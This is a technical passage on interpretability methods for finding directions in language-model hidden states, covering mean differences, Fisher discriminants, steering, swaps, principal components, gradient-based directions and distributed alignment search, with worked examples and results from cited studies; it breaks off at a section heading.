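With a very strong ridge penalty, a probe for a variable with two classes points along the difference between the class means. This difference can also be computed directly. If μ₁ is the average hidden state over examples of one class and μ₀ the average over examples of the other, then Δ = μ₁ − μ₀, scaled to length 1, is the mean-difference direction. Computing it takes one forward pass per example and no fitting. It usually separates the classes less well than a trained probe, but pushing the hidden state along it often changes the output more than pushing along the probe's direction.

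### Filters and patterns

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain the difference using the distinction between filters and patterns that Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) drew for brain recordings. A filter is the best direction for reading a variable, and a pattern is the direction in which the hidden state moves when the variable changes.

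Suppose one microphone picks up a speaker and traffic noise, and a second picks up only the traffic. The best estimate of the voice subtracts the second signal from the first, so the filter has a large negative weight on the second microphone, even though the speaker's voice never reaches it. The pattern has a zero there because the second signal doesn't change when the speaker talks. *Envelope reconstruction of speech and music highlights stronger tracking of speech* warns that the weights of models that reconstruct sound from EEG may likewise cancel irrelevant correlations instead of showing a neural response.

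A probe is trained only to read a variable accurately, so its direction is a filter. Fel and colleagues argue that questions about what a model relies on call for the pattern, which is the direction v along which the hidden state moves when the variable changes. An output with readout direction r ignores the variable exactly when r·v = 0. An output that is insensitive to the filter direction can still respond to v.

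### The Fisher discriminant

For two classes, the standard filter is the Fisher discriminant. Let Σ_W be the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how hidden states of the same class vary together. Along a direction w, the class means are w·Δ apart, and the variance within a class is wᵀΣ_W w. The discriminant maximises (w·Δ)² / (wᵀΣ_W w). Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives

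Δ / (w·Δ) = Σ_W w / (wᵀΣ_W w).

Both denominators are single numbers, so Σ_W w is a multiple of Δ. The discriminant w is therefore proportional to Σ_W⁻¹Δ, and multiplying it by the covariance Σ_W recovers the direction of the mean difference Δ. The total covariance also works, because it differs from Σ_W only by a multiple of ΔΔᵀ, which adds another multiple of Δ. Fel and colleagues point out that a least-squares probe trained on the class labels has the same direction as the discriminant.

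*Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* gives the formula for converting several filters to patterns at once, A = ΣWΣ_s⁻¹. The columns of W are the filters, the columns of A are the patterns, Σ is the covariance of the recorded signals, and Σ_s is the covariance of the filters' outputs. Multiplying by Σ_s⁻¹ only mixes the columns of ΣW, so the patterns span the same subspace as ΣW. A researcher with a multi-class probe can use this formula to get a subspace of patterns.

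### A worked example

If two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 within each class, and the mean difference is Δ = (1, 0), then the inverse covariance times Δ is (1, −0.9)/0.19. The discriminant therefore points along (1, −0.9), 42 degrees from the mean difference. It includes the second coordinate, even though that coordinate has the same mean in both classes, because subtracting it cancels most of the noise in the first.

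When the base comes from one class and the source from the other, their hidden states differ by Δ on average. For a linear output, swapping along u then changes the output by (r·u)(u·Δ) on average. The table shows this change as a share of the average change from swapping the whole state. It also gives the AUROC for normally distributed states, which is the probability that a random example of one class scores higher along the direction than a random example of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

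| Direction | AUROC | Effect if r = (1, 0) | Effect if r = (1, −0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant, (1, −0.9) | 0.95 | 55% | 100% |
| With a ridge term of 1, (2, −0.9) | 0.87 | 83% | 117% |
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 0.76 | 100% | 100% |

If later layers read only the first coordinate, swapping along the best classifier of the three has the weakest effect. If later layers subtract the noise themselves, so that r = (1, −0.9), swapping along the discriminant transfers the full effect. The right direction therefore depends on how the model's later layers use the hidden states, and it can't be determined from the hidden states alone.

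Swapping along the mean difference reproduces 100% of the effect in both columns, but only on average. In the last column, the swap leaves out the second coordinate's contribution, so the error for a typical pair is 1.27, more than the average effect of 1. The discriminant reproduces the full effect for every pair. The direction that gives 117% also fails to reproduce the effect accurately. It overshoots because it lies near the midpoint between the readout direction and the mean difference, where the average effect is largest.

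The 100% also isn't evidence that the network stores the variable along Δ. A linear output guarantees this match for any readout direction, as it does with a single pair of prompts. To learn more, a researcher has to check whether the swap along Δ and the full swap agree on each pair.

### Steering along the whole family

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions between the two extremes, using the family

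w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δ.

A large λ gives the mean difference, and a smaller one adjusts more for the covariance. Ridge regression on the class labels produces the same directions, so changing λ is like changing the penalty on a probe. The researchers couldn't compute the full discriminant because they had fewer examples than dimensions, so Σ_W had no inverse. With their smallest λ, the direction instead approaches the part of Δ that lies in directions along which examples of the same class don't differ.

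They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Because the scale of the hidden states differs so much between models, they measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. τ is about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. They computed 14 directions for truthfulness, from true and false answers to TruthfulQA benchmark questions, and 14 for sentiment, from positive and negative Yelp reviews.

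A longer push changes more of the model's behaviour, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at the same level of side effects. They pushed along each direction until the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences reached a set Kullback–Leibler divergence from its predictions without the push. For truthfulness, they then measured how much the log-probability of the true answer rose relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

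In all six combinations of model and concept, the directions with λ near τ classified best, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out texts, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the directions are much closer to the mean difference. The effects were modest. Steering along the mean difference multiplied the odds of a positive word by 1.8 to 2.3.

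The table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best direction on half of the held-out data and scored it on the other half. In the main runs, the texts they used to compute the directions differed from the prompts they steered. The columns for matched texts come from a control in which the texts and prompts were much more alike.

| Concept and model | λ = τ, main | λ = τ, matched | Best, main | Best, matched |
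|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

In the main runs, no direction steered truthfulness clearly better than the mean difference. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, but with matched texts this advantage vanished in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The 1.87 for Gemma mostly reflects a weaker mean difference. Removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19, and even the direction at λ = τ then steered better than the mean difference. There is good evidence that the best steering direction lies closer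 to the mean difference than the best classifier does, but not that the mean difference itself is the best choice.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, with six directions instead of 14. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the steering optimum was closer to the mean difference than the classifying optimum was. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all. In 55 of the 59, the near-best ranges for classifying and steering did not overlap, although the criterion allowed them to. The 60 results are far from independent, since they come from three models and two datasets, but they make it unlikely that the gap depends on the choice of one particular layer.

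A simple model explains most of the pattern. It assumes that only the part of a push along Δ affects the output, so a direction's effect is its cosine with Δ times the length of the longest push the side-effect limit allows. At λ = τ, the cosines were 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as along Δ. Across the 14 directions, the model's predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00. The predictions were too low for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, where the part of the push perpendicular to Δ must also have steered the output.

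### From steering to swaps

Sadeghi and Becker tested steering along single directions, by addition and, in a further control, by rotation. They did not test swaps or subspaces. The effect of steering by a fixed length depends only on r·u, while the effect of a swap also includes the factor u·d, whose average is u·Δ when the inputs come from opposite classes.

On average, then, a swap should favour the mean difference even more than steering does. For truthfulness in Llama, steering at λ = τ had 21% of the effect of steering along Δ. If the output is linear, the corresponding figure for the average swap is 4%, which is 21% divided by the extra push (about 1.4) and multiplied by the cosine (about 0.27). The same correction would shrink the advantage of the intermediate directions for sentiment.

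The mean difference may be less reliable for swaps between individual pairs of inputs than for steering. The AUROC is also the share of opposite-class pairs in which a swap moves the state the expected way along the direction. For truthfulness in Gemma, it was only 0.60 along the mean difference, so swaps would move the state the wrong way in 40% of pairs, even though steering along the same direction worked. Swaps need a direction that affects the output and along which the two inputs' states reliably differ. The best value of λ for swaps, which nobody has measured in these models, could therefore differ from the best one for steering.

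Carrying directions from one model to another gives separate evidence that filters and patterns are different kinds of object. If a linear map M turns the hidden states of one model into those of another, a pattern v becomes Mv, because it is a displacement. A filter must instead be multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map to keep its scores the same. Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps in both directions on neutral text. Gemma's mean differences, carried into Llama and Qwen as displacements, steered at 62% to 81% of the strength of those models' own mean differences. When they were carried over as if they were probes, the effect was between −13% and 7%.

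### Continuum regression

Fel and colleagues describe a longer family that continues past the mean difference. Let R²(v) be the squared correlation between the label and the hidden state's coordinate along v, and V(v) the variance of that coordinate. Continuum regression, which Stone and Brooks introduced in 1990, chooses the unit vector that maximises

R²(v) · V(v)^γ.

At γ = 0, only the correlation counts, and the best direction is the Fisher discriminant. At γ = 1, the product is proportional to (v·Δ)² for balanced classes, so the best direction is the mean difference. As γ grows to infinity, only variance counts, and the best direction is the top principal component. Between 0 and 1, setting the derivative to zero gives (Σ + λI)v ∝ Δ with λ = γV/(1 − γ). Sadeghi and Becker tested this same set of directions with different experiments.

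Fel and colleagues trained classifiers to tell landbirds from waterbirds on top of a frozen image model, DINOv2. In the training images, every landbird had a land background and every waterbird a water background, so a classifier could predict the labels from either the bird or the background. They estimated a background direction and penalised the classifier for relying on it, then measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

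Worst-group accuracy was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one when the discriminant was used as the background direction. Both exceeded 94% with the mean difference. Accuracy was about equally good for γ between 1 and 2, with a gain of 1.5 points for the nonlinear classifier near 1.5. It fell again as the direction turned towards the principal component.

In this experiment, the penalty at γ = 0 made the classifier insensitive to changes along the discriminant, but the classifier still relied on the background. A swap along a discriminant could therefore leave the output unchanged even in a network that uses the variable. The experiment trained new classifiers, however, and did not examine an existing network.

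In the two-coordinate example, another linear probe can still separate the classes with an AUROC of 0.63 after the discriminant is projected out. Projecting out the mean difference instead makes the class means coincide, so every linear score has the same average in both classes.

### How far apart the directions are in practice

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) compared the directions for 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They took hidden states from the models' written reasoning and patched each one into a prompt that asked for an immediate answer. The probes predicted whether the patched model would answer correctly.

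They multiplied each logistic probe's weights by the covariance of the hidden states to get its pattern. The median cosine between the pattern and the mean difference was 0.99 in both models, which is close to what the algebra guarantees. For least squares, it would be exactly 1. The cosine between the weights and the pattern is more informative. Its median was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen, or angles of 73 and 77 degrees. These are much wider than the 42 degrees in the worked example.

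The probe weights also depended more on the training questions than the mean differences did. The researchers trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The median cosine between the two least similar versions was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the mean differences.

A stable direction is not necessarily effective, however. Mehrafarin and Konstas built directions by subtracting half the mean of the failed states from the mean of the successful ones, then turned the hidden state to point along them. This raised Llama's average accuracy from 46% to 85% when they built a separate direction for each question, using the correct answer to label its states. With directions averaged over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. They did not intervene along the probe weights, so their results do not show whether the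 mean-based directions or the probe weights work better.

### What else the mean difference picks up

The mean difference equals the pattern only if nothing else differs on average between the classes. Suppose true statements in a dataset also tend to be longer. Δ is then the sum of a difference due to truth and a difference due to length. A swap along Δ copies a mixture of the two, and the researcher may mistake an effect of length for an effect of truth.

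In such a case the discriminant can be the better choice. Suppose the first coordinate represents truth, with a within-class variance of 0.1, and the second represents length, with a variance of 1. They are uncorrelated, and the class means differ by 1 in both, so Δ = (1, 1). The discriminant points along (10, 1) because length varies more within each class and so predicts the label less well. If later layers use only the truth coordinate, and a pair of prompts differs only in truth, a swap along the mean difference transfers 50% of the effect and one along the discriminant transfers 99%. The ranking was the opposite in the earlier example, where the second coordinate carried noise unrelated to the label.

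Sadeghi and Becker found this kind of mixture in a direction for "unknown". They labelled factual questions by whether any of a model's six answers was correct. The models had declined to answer most of the questions without a correct answer (82% in Llama, 92% in Qwen and 68% in Gemma). As they note, the mean difference mainly separates questions the model will decline from those it will get right. Steering along it made the models say "I don't know" more often, which fits a direction for declining at least as well as one for lacking knowledge. A direction computed from wrong answers alone might have separated declining from lacking knowledge, but Sadeghi and Becker did not test one.

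Fel and colleagues avoided much of the problem by computing their background direction from pairs of images that showed the same bird on land and on water. Averaging the differences cancels everything about the bird. Such clean pairs are rarer in language, where small changes in wording can matter. The same researchers compared three mean-difference vectors for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to give in when a user disagrees. The most effective vector came from replies that stated the agreement or disagreement in words. A vector from replies containing only the answer letter steered the model less well.

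The difference of class means has sampling error even when the data are balanced. With 500 examples per class, a component unrelated to the label will still have a difference in means of about 0.063 times its standard deviation. If its standard deviation is 100, that difference is 6.3. If the real difference is 1 along some other component, the estimated direction is then 81 degrees from the true one. Least squares has the opposite problem, because it gives irrelevant components more weight the less they vary.

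This may be part of what went wrong in Gemma. According to Sadeghi and Becker, Gemma's mean difference contains a large component that neither separates the classes nor steers the model. Their family of directions, (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δ, offers a partial remedy. A moderate λ divides that component by its large variance while keeping the lowest-variance components from dominating the direction.

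## Directions that vary most and directions that later layers read

The first-order effect of a swap along a direction u is (r·u)(u·d), the output's response to u times the difference between the two inputs' hidden states along u. Principal component analysis uses only the differences between hidden states, while methods based on gradients or weight matrices use only the response. None of these methods needs a trained probe, and some need no labels, but any of them can favour a direction that contributes little to the output on real inputs.

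### Three procedures based on variance

To find the principal components of all activations, a researcher collects hidden states from many inputs, subtracts their average and makes the results the rows of a matrix. The right singular vectors of this matrix are the principal components, and the first r span the subspace. This method finds a variable only if it is among the largest sources of variation in the chosen inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that principal components must be at right angles, while the features a network represents may overlap.

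A different procedure starts from pairs of inputs that differ in the variable and, ideally, in little else. It takes the difference δ_i = h_i⁺ − h_i⁻ for each pair, which cancels whatever the two states share. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) then subtracts the average difference from every δ_i and keeps the top singular vectors. If changing the variable moves every state by the same vector, that vector is the average difference, and subtracting it removes the variable's effect from the differences. The singular vectors then describe only how individual pairs deviate from the average.

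In the third procedure, the researcher computes the mean hidden state of each class, subtracts the average of these means from each class mean, and takes the singular vectors of the result. With k classes, this gives at most k − 1 dimensions, and with two classes it gives the mean-difference direction. The procedure assumes that each class shifts the hidden state by a constant offset.

A small example shows how far the results can diverge. Suppose that the hidden state has three coordinates:

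- The topic has a standard deviation of 10 and is the same for both prompts in a pair.
- The variable of interest is +1 or −1.
- Incidental wording has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent for each prompt.

The table shows the mean square, along each coordinate, of the vectors that each procedure decomposes.

| Procedure | Topic | Variable | Wording | First direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
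| All activations | 100 | 1 | 1 | Topic |
| Paired differences, centred | 0 | 0 | 2 | Wording |
| Paired differences, not centred | 0 | 4 | 2 | Variable |
| Class means | 0 | 1 | 0 | Variable |

The last row leaves out sampling error. With 100 pairs, it would typically tilt the class-mean direction by about 4 degrees. With 100 unrelated prompts per class, differences in topic would no longer cancel out, and the tilt would be about 35 degrees.

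Centred differences can still contain useful directions, for instance when the size of the shift varies from pair to pair. In *HeadEdit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to pairs of desirable and undesirable replies to the same prompt, covering three faults: unnecessary tool calls, refusals of harmless requests, and giving in to a user's false claim. They then rescaled the final hidden state's component in the resulting subspace, just before the unembedding. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and fault.

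On Qwen3-4B, the share of correct decisions about tool use rose from 57.0% to 66.1% with one method and stayed at 57.0% with steering along the average difference. On Llama-3.2-3B, steering along the average difference did better, reaching 70.0% compared with 67.0% for the other method. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of direction, because the two methods also edit different layers in different ways.

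### What the largest components contain

In trained language models, a single component can hold nearly all the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, a small open model, the first component holds 5% of the variance at the embedding, 92% to 93% in layers 3 to 6, and 64% at the last layer. In untrained copies of the model, it never holds more than about 5%.

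The final normalisation, which rescales every state to a similar length, reduces the share from 64% to 6%. This suggests that a few very long hidden states produce most of the variance. A researcher can limit their influence by scaling every state to length 1 before computing the components.

A direction with this much variance may have no effect on the output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Braun and colleagues (2024) resample-ablated the highest-variance direction at one site in a model. The ablation had no functional effect at positions after the first token. Yet a sparse autoencoder trained to reconstruct the hidden states had devoted 593 of its learned features to that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output had devoted only two. The ridge probe in the birth-year experiment on Llama-2-7B also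 put little weight on the top component.

Directions with little variance can matter a great deal to a model's predictions. *Variance Is Not Importance* kept only the top principal components of the hidden state in blocks 3 to 8 of GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Perplexity was 47 with the full hidden state. It rose to 3,441 with only the top 8 components, which hold about 95% of the variance, and was still 145 with the top 256, which hold about 99.9%. The remaining 512 directions therefore matter to the model's predictions, although they hold only about 0.1% of the variance. The experiment never removed the top components alone, so it doesn't show that they are useless.

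The same paper compared the top 128 principal components at block 15 of Mistral 7B with the 128 directions there that correlate best with the final block's output. The two sets overlapped by 4%. Random subspaces would overlap by about 3%, since 128 is 3% of the model's 4,096 dimensions, so choosing directions by variance was hardly better than chance at finding the predictive ones.

### Language subspaces in four models

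Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared variance-based subspaces for the language of a prompt. They used 7,500 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, each in eleven languages, and a separate set of 250 translated problems called MGSM. They took the hidden state at the last token of each prompt in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and built four kinds of subspace at each layer:

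- Class means: the singular vectors of the eleven language means, which allow a rank of at most 10.
- Within-problem differences: the principal components of each state minus the average over that problem's translations, with every residual scaled to length 1.
- All activations: the principal components of the scaled states, without language labels.
- Random: a random subspace of the same rank.

The within-problem method also centres its data, but this does not remove the variable. With two languages, for example, each problem's residuals are equal and opposite, so their average is already zero.

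One measure of how well a subspace describes a change of language is |Qᵀv|²/|v|², where v is the difference between the states for two translations of the same problem. This is the share of v's squared length that lies inside the subspace. Averaged over problems and all 55 pairs of languages, the share at rank 10 was lowest between 51% and 67% of the way through each model. At these low points on MGSM, the class-mean subspaces captured 24.0% to 44.8% and the within-problem subspaces 29.6% to 46.2%. In the Qwen2.5-7B model on held-out MATH problems, raising the rank of the within-problem subspace from 10 to 100 increased the share from 47.9% to 74.0%. A random subspace of rank 100 captured 2.8%.

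Principal components of all activations were a much stronger control. At the low points on MGSM, they captured more than the class means did in two models, 26.5% against 24.0% in R1-Distill-7B and 34.6% against 32.8% in GLM-Z1-9B. The within-problem subspaces captured more than the activation components in all four models, but they are built in a way that nearly maximises this measure. The result for the activation components also depends on the data, because language is a large source of variation in a balanced set of prompts in eleven languages but would not vary at all in English-only text.

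Punglia and colleagues then projected each subspace out of the MGSM states and tested linear probes for language on the result. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on the original states and tested after a rank-10 subspace was removed. Chance accuracy is about 9%.

| Model | Class means | Within-problem differences | All activations | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% |
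| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% |

When the researchers retrained the probes on the projected states, accuracy was at least 99.7% at every layer and rank they tested, up to rank 100. The language could therefore still be identified from what remained of the hidden states after each subspace was removed. The low accuracies in the table show that the original probes relied on the removed directions. They don't show that those directions are specific to language, because removing the unlabelled components lowered accuracy as much in three of the models.

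The last experiment edited the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B while the model read each problem, weakening their component in the subspace in the middle layers and strengthening it in the upper layers. The edit with the highest accuracy, which used class means at rank 10, raised MGSM accuracy from 62.8% to 65.8%. But it lowered the share of responses in the right language from 99.8% to 80.6%, so the share that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%.

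A rank-1 edit raised that joint share to 64.2%, but it was the best of 37 configurations, and the researchers chose and scored it on the same problems. They did not try activation components or random subspaces in this experiment, so it can't show whether using the language labels to choose the subspace affected the model's answers.

### The gradient direction for name position

The readout direction r is the gradient of a number that the model computes later, taken with respect to the hidden state. A researcher chooses the number, runs a prompt, and finds the gradient by backpropagation. The number could be a difference between two logits, but Makelov and colleagues used attention scores when they looked for name position in GPT-2 small. They took the difference between the three Name Mover heads' scores for the repeated name (John) and for the correct one (Mary), because these heads copy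 whichever name they attend to.

Each head computes a query W_Q·norm(h) from the hidden state h at the last token and compares it with a key vector k at each earlier position. In GPT-2 small, the score is their dot product divided by 8, so up to a constant the difference for one head is

s = (k_John − k_Mary) · W_Q·norm(h) / 8.

The keys come from earlier positions and do not depend on h. Since s stays nearly linear in h despite the normalisation, its gradient is close to a multiple of W_Qᵀ(k_John − k_Mary) at any h. This is why a local gradient remained accurate for a full swap.

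A gradient taken after the attention softmax would have been less reliable. If the scores for two names differ by 4, the attention weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and they are one-fourteenth as sensitive to the scores as they would be at a tie. Heads that already put nearly all their attention on one name would therefore contribute little to the gradient, even though a large enough change could shift that attention to the other name.

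Makelov and colleagues swapped along the gradient direction in the residual stream after layer 8. They also split this direction into a part that the three heads' query matrices can read, which lies in a 192-dimensional subspace, and a part that the matrices cannot read.

| Swapped part | Fractional logit difference decrease | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
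| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Readable part of the gradient | 106.5% | 40.6% |
| Unreadable part of the gradient | 2.2% | 0% |

One direction out of 768 thus reproduced most of the effect of the full swap. The gradient would produce a similar match for any nearly linear quantity, so this match alone doesn't show that the network stores name position along it. Better evidence is that the hidden states separated clearly along the gradient according to whether the correct name came first or second. The gradient also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with a direction that the researchers trained on the outcomes of swaps, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

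The trained direction flipped more predictions than the gradient did. The researchers suggest that it also influences attention heads other than the three they used to define the gradient. Defining the gradient this way requires already knowing which components read the variable. The weight matrices alone could not have identified those components here, because the query matrices of all the later heads together can read every direction in the residual stream.

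### Averages over many contexts

A gradient describes a single prompt. To find directions that matter more generally, Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* computes each layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final residual stream with respect to the hidden state at that layer. It averages this matrix over token positions, all later positions and a thousand prompts, then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. Each row of the product corresponds to one vocabulary token and is the direction that most raises that token's logit on average.

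The paper tests these directions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each concept, it takes the hidden state just before the model answers a "Tell me about" prompt for that concept, and subtracts an average over 100 other concepts. It then splits the resulting vector into a combination of 16 token directions and a remainder. The combination accounts for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

In the test, the model thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and named it. Swapping the item's combination for another item's brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders did so in only 5%, although the edits had the same length. Swapping the token directions did so in 88%.

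The low rate for the remainder is strong evidence that most of a concept vector's variance has little to do with naming the concept. The high rates are less surprising, because the researchers selected the token directions for their effect on the words the model produces, which is also what the test measures. Shi and colleagues note that the averaged Jacobian misses nonlinear effects and that they know of no replication outside Anthropic's proprietary models.

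In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) use the singular vectors of the averaged Jacobian instead. In Gemma-2-2B, they treat the 1,536 directions with the largest average effect on the final state as "live" and the other 768 as "quiet". They warn that a quiet direction may still carry meaning or matter in some contexts.

Effects with opposite signs cancel in an average. Name position is a likely example. The same push along its direction favours "Mary" in one prompt and "John" in another, depending on the order of the names, so its average effect on either word could be close to zero. Averaging rrᵀ instead of r and taking the top eigenvectors would avoid this cancellation, because rrᵀ is the same for r and −r.

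### Directions the output matrix nearly ignores

Estimating sensitivity takes less compute with the singular vectors of the unembedding matrix, which require no prompts or gradients. Each singular value is the length of the change in the logits per unit step along its vector. Cancedda (2024) called the directions with the smallest 5% of singular values the "dark space" and proposed that its main purpose is to let the first token act as an attention sink, a position that heads can attend to when they have nothing to retrieve.

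In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the dark space matters at other positions. They gave models 64 random tokens and then the same 64 again, which the models normally copy almost perfectly. They then swapped the dark part of the hidden states between sequences, at the same position and in four consecutive layers, leaving the first token unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced copying accuracy nearly to zero when the first of the four layers was anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20.

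The control subspace came from the middle of the singular value spectrum and was chosen to damage the prediction of ordinary text by the same amount. Swapping it left copying largely intact. The effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but accuracy still fell more than with the control.

They also used questions with a passage that contradicts well-known facts, and questions the models had to answer from memory. This time they shuffled the dark parts between positions within each prompt, in layers 20 to 23. The table shows how often the models preferred the answer in the passage or, for the memory questions, the true answer.

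| Model and questions | No edit | Middle of the spectrum | Dark space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, passage (NQ-Swap) | 88% | 81% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B, passage (ConflictQA) | 98% | 99% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B, memory (cities) | 100% | 83% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, passage (NQ-Swap) | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, passage (ConflictQA) | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, memory (cities) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

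The Qwen results are good evidence that the model uses these directions to retrieve information from its context. The contrast with the control is weaker in some earlier layers, where shuffling the middle of the spectrum also made the models less likely to use the passage.

A direction that the unembedding barely responds to can still affect the output, though Kuleshova and colleagues have not identified the mechanism. The unembedding acts only on the final hidden state. At earlier layers, attention heads and MLPs can read the dark space and write what they compute into other directions. A researcher who discarded directions because the unembedding barely responds to them would miss this route. The averaged Jacobian includes it, at least to first order.

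### Variance and sensitivity together

A linear output with three uncorrelated coordinates shows how variance and sensitivity can each mislead.

| Coordinate | Standard deviation | Change in output per unit | Typical contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |

B accounts for 98% of the variance in the output, but the first principal component is A, and the gradient lies within 6 degrees of C. If two inputs differ by 1 along B and are otherwise identical, a swap along A has no effect. A swap along the gradient produces the full change of 1 in the output, but it moves B by only 0.01. Nearly all of the effect comes from moving C by 0.1, which is ten times its standard deviation on real inputs.

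*Variance Is Not Importance* defines the importance of a direction as its variance times its sensitivity. For swaps between random pairs of inputs, the corresponding quantity is the mean squared effect, which is 2(r·u)² times the variance along u. B has the largest value of the three coordinates, but not of all directions. A swap along an equal mixture of A and C typically has about 500 times the effect of a swap along B, because the mixture varies because of A and affects the output because of C.

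## Subspaces trained on the outcome of the swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction on the outcome of the swap, and so accounts for both factors of (r·u)(u·d) at once. Geiger and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to replace brute-force comparisons of hand-picked groups of neurons, which take too long in large networks.

### The procedure

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) gave Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, a price range and an amount, and told it to answer "Yes" only if the amount was within the range. One hypothesis is that the model first checks whether the amount is above the lower limit, stores the result, and then combines it with a check of the upper limit.

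1. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small algorithm with a named variable, here "above the lower limit", and chooses a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k.
2. The researcher draws a base and a source prompt and runs the algorithm on the base, with the variable set to its value in the source. Suppose the base has the range $3 to $8 and the amount $2, while the source has the range $2 to $6 and the amount $9. The right answer to both is "No". But the source amount is above its lower limit, and $2 is below the base's upper limit of $8, so the algorithm predicts "Yes" after the swap.
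3. Training starts from k random orthonormal directions, the columns of Q. To keep them orthonormal, gradient descent changes an unconstrained matrix, and the software computes Q from it at every step.
4. The network processes the source, and the researcher records its hidden state. The network then processes the base with the swap in place.
5. The loss is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the network gives to the predicted answer y, averaged over many pairs.
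6. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the loss back to Q. Only Q changes, and the network's own weights stay fixed.
7. The researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that played no part in training.

Some training pairs should have the same value of the variable in both prompts, so that the algorithm predicts no change. Otherwise, a direction that pushes every answer towards "Yes" could achieve a low loss.

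### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a small network that takes two pairs of objects and determines whether the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. They hypothesised that the network computes the two equalities separately. In its first layer, which has 16 neurons, swapping two dimensions per equality reached an accuracy of 0.97, and swapping eight reached 1.00. The best accuracy from swapping groups of neurons was 0.73. When they tested the identity of the first object as the variable instead, accuracy never exceeded 0.55, compared with 0.50 for guessing. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the training data.

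They also trained subspaces for a version of BERT, an older language model, that decides whether one sentence entails another. The two sentences differ in one word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. Swapping 64 dimensions in layer 9 transferred the relation between the two words with an accuracy of 1.00, which suggests that the model stores a yes-or-no value for whether the first word entails the second.

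A further test contradicted this interpretation. The researchers kept the subspace fixed and trained a second rotation inside it to test whether half of it held only the first word's identity. Swapping that half gave an accuracy of 0.97. The subspace therefore holds something close to a record of the two words, from which later layers can compute the relation. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so even a perfect score cannot show whether the subspace stores the relation itself or only the words needed to compute it. In the equality network, the same test gave an accuracy of 0.51, so its subspace did not merely hold the objects.

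As a control, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that could not do the equality task. DAS found nothing in small networks, but accuracy rose once the hidden layer was far wider than the 16-number input. They concluded that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour from random structure. The rise in wide networks also means the search can exploit random structure to some extent, which matters because language models' hidden states are thousands of numbers wide.

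### Learning the number of dimensions

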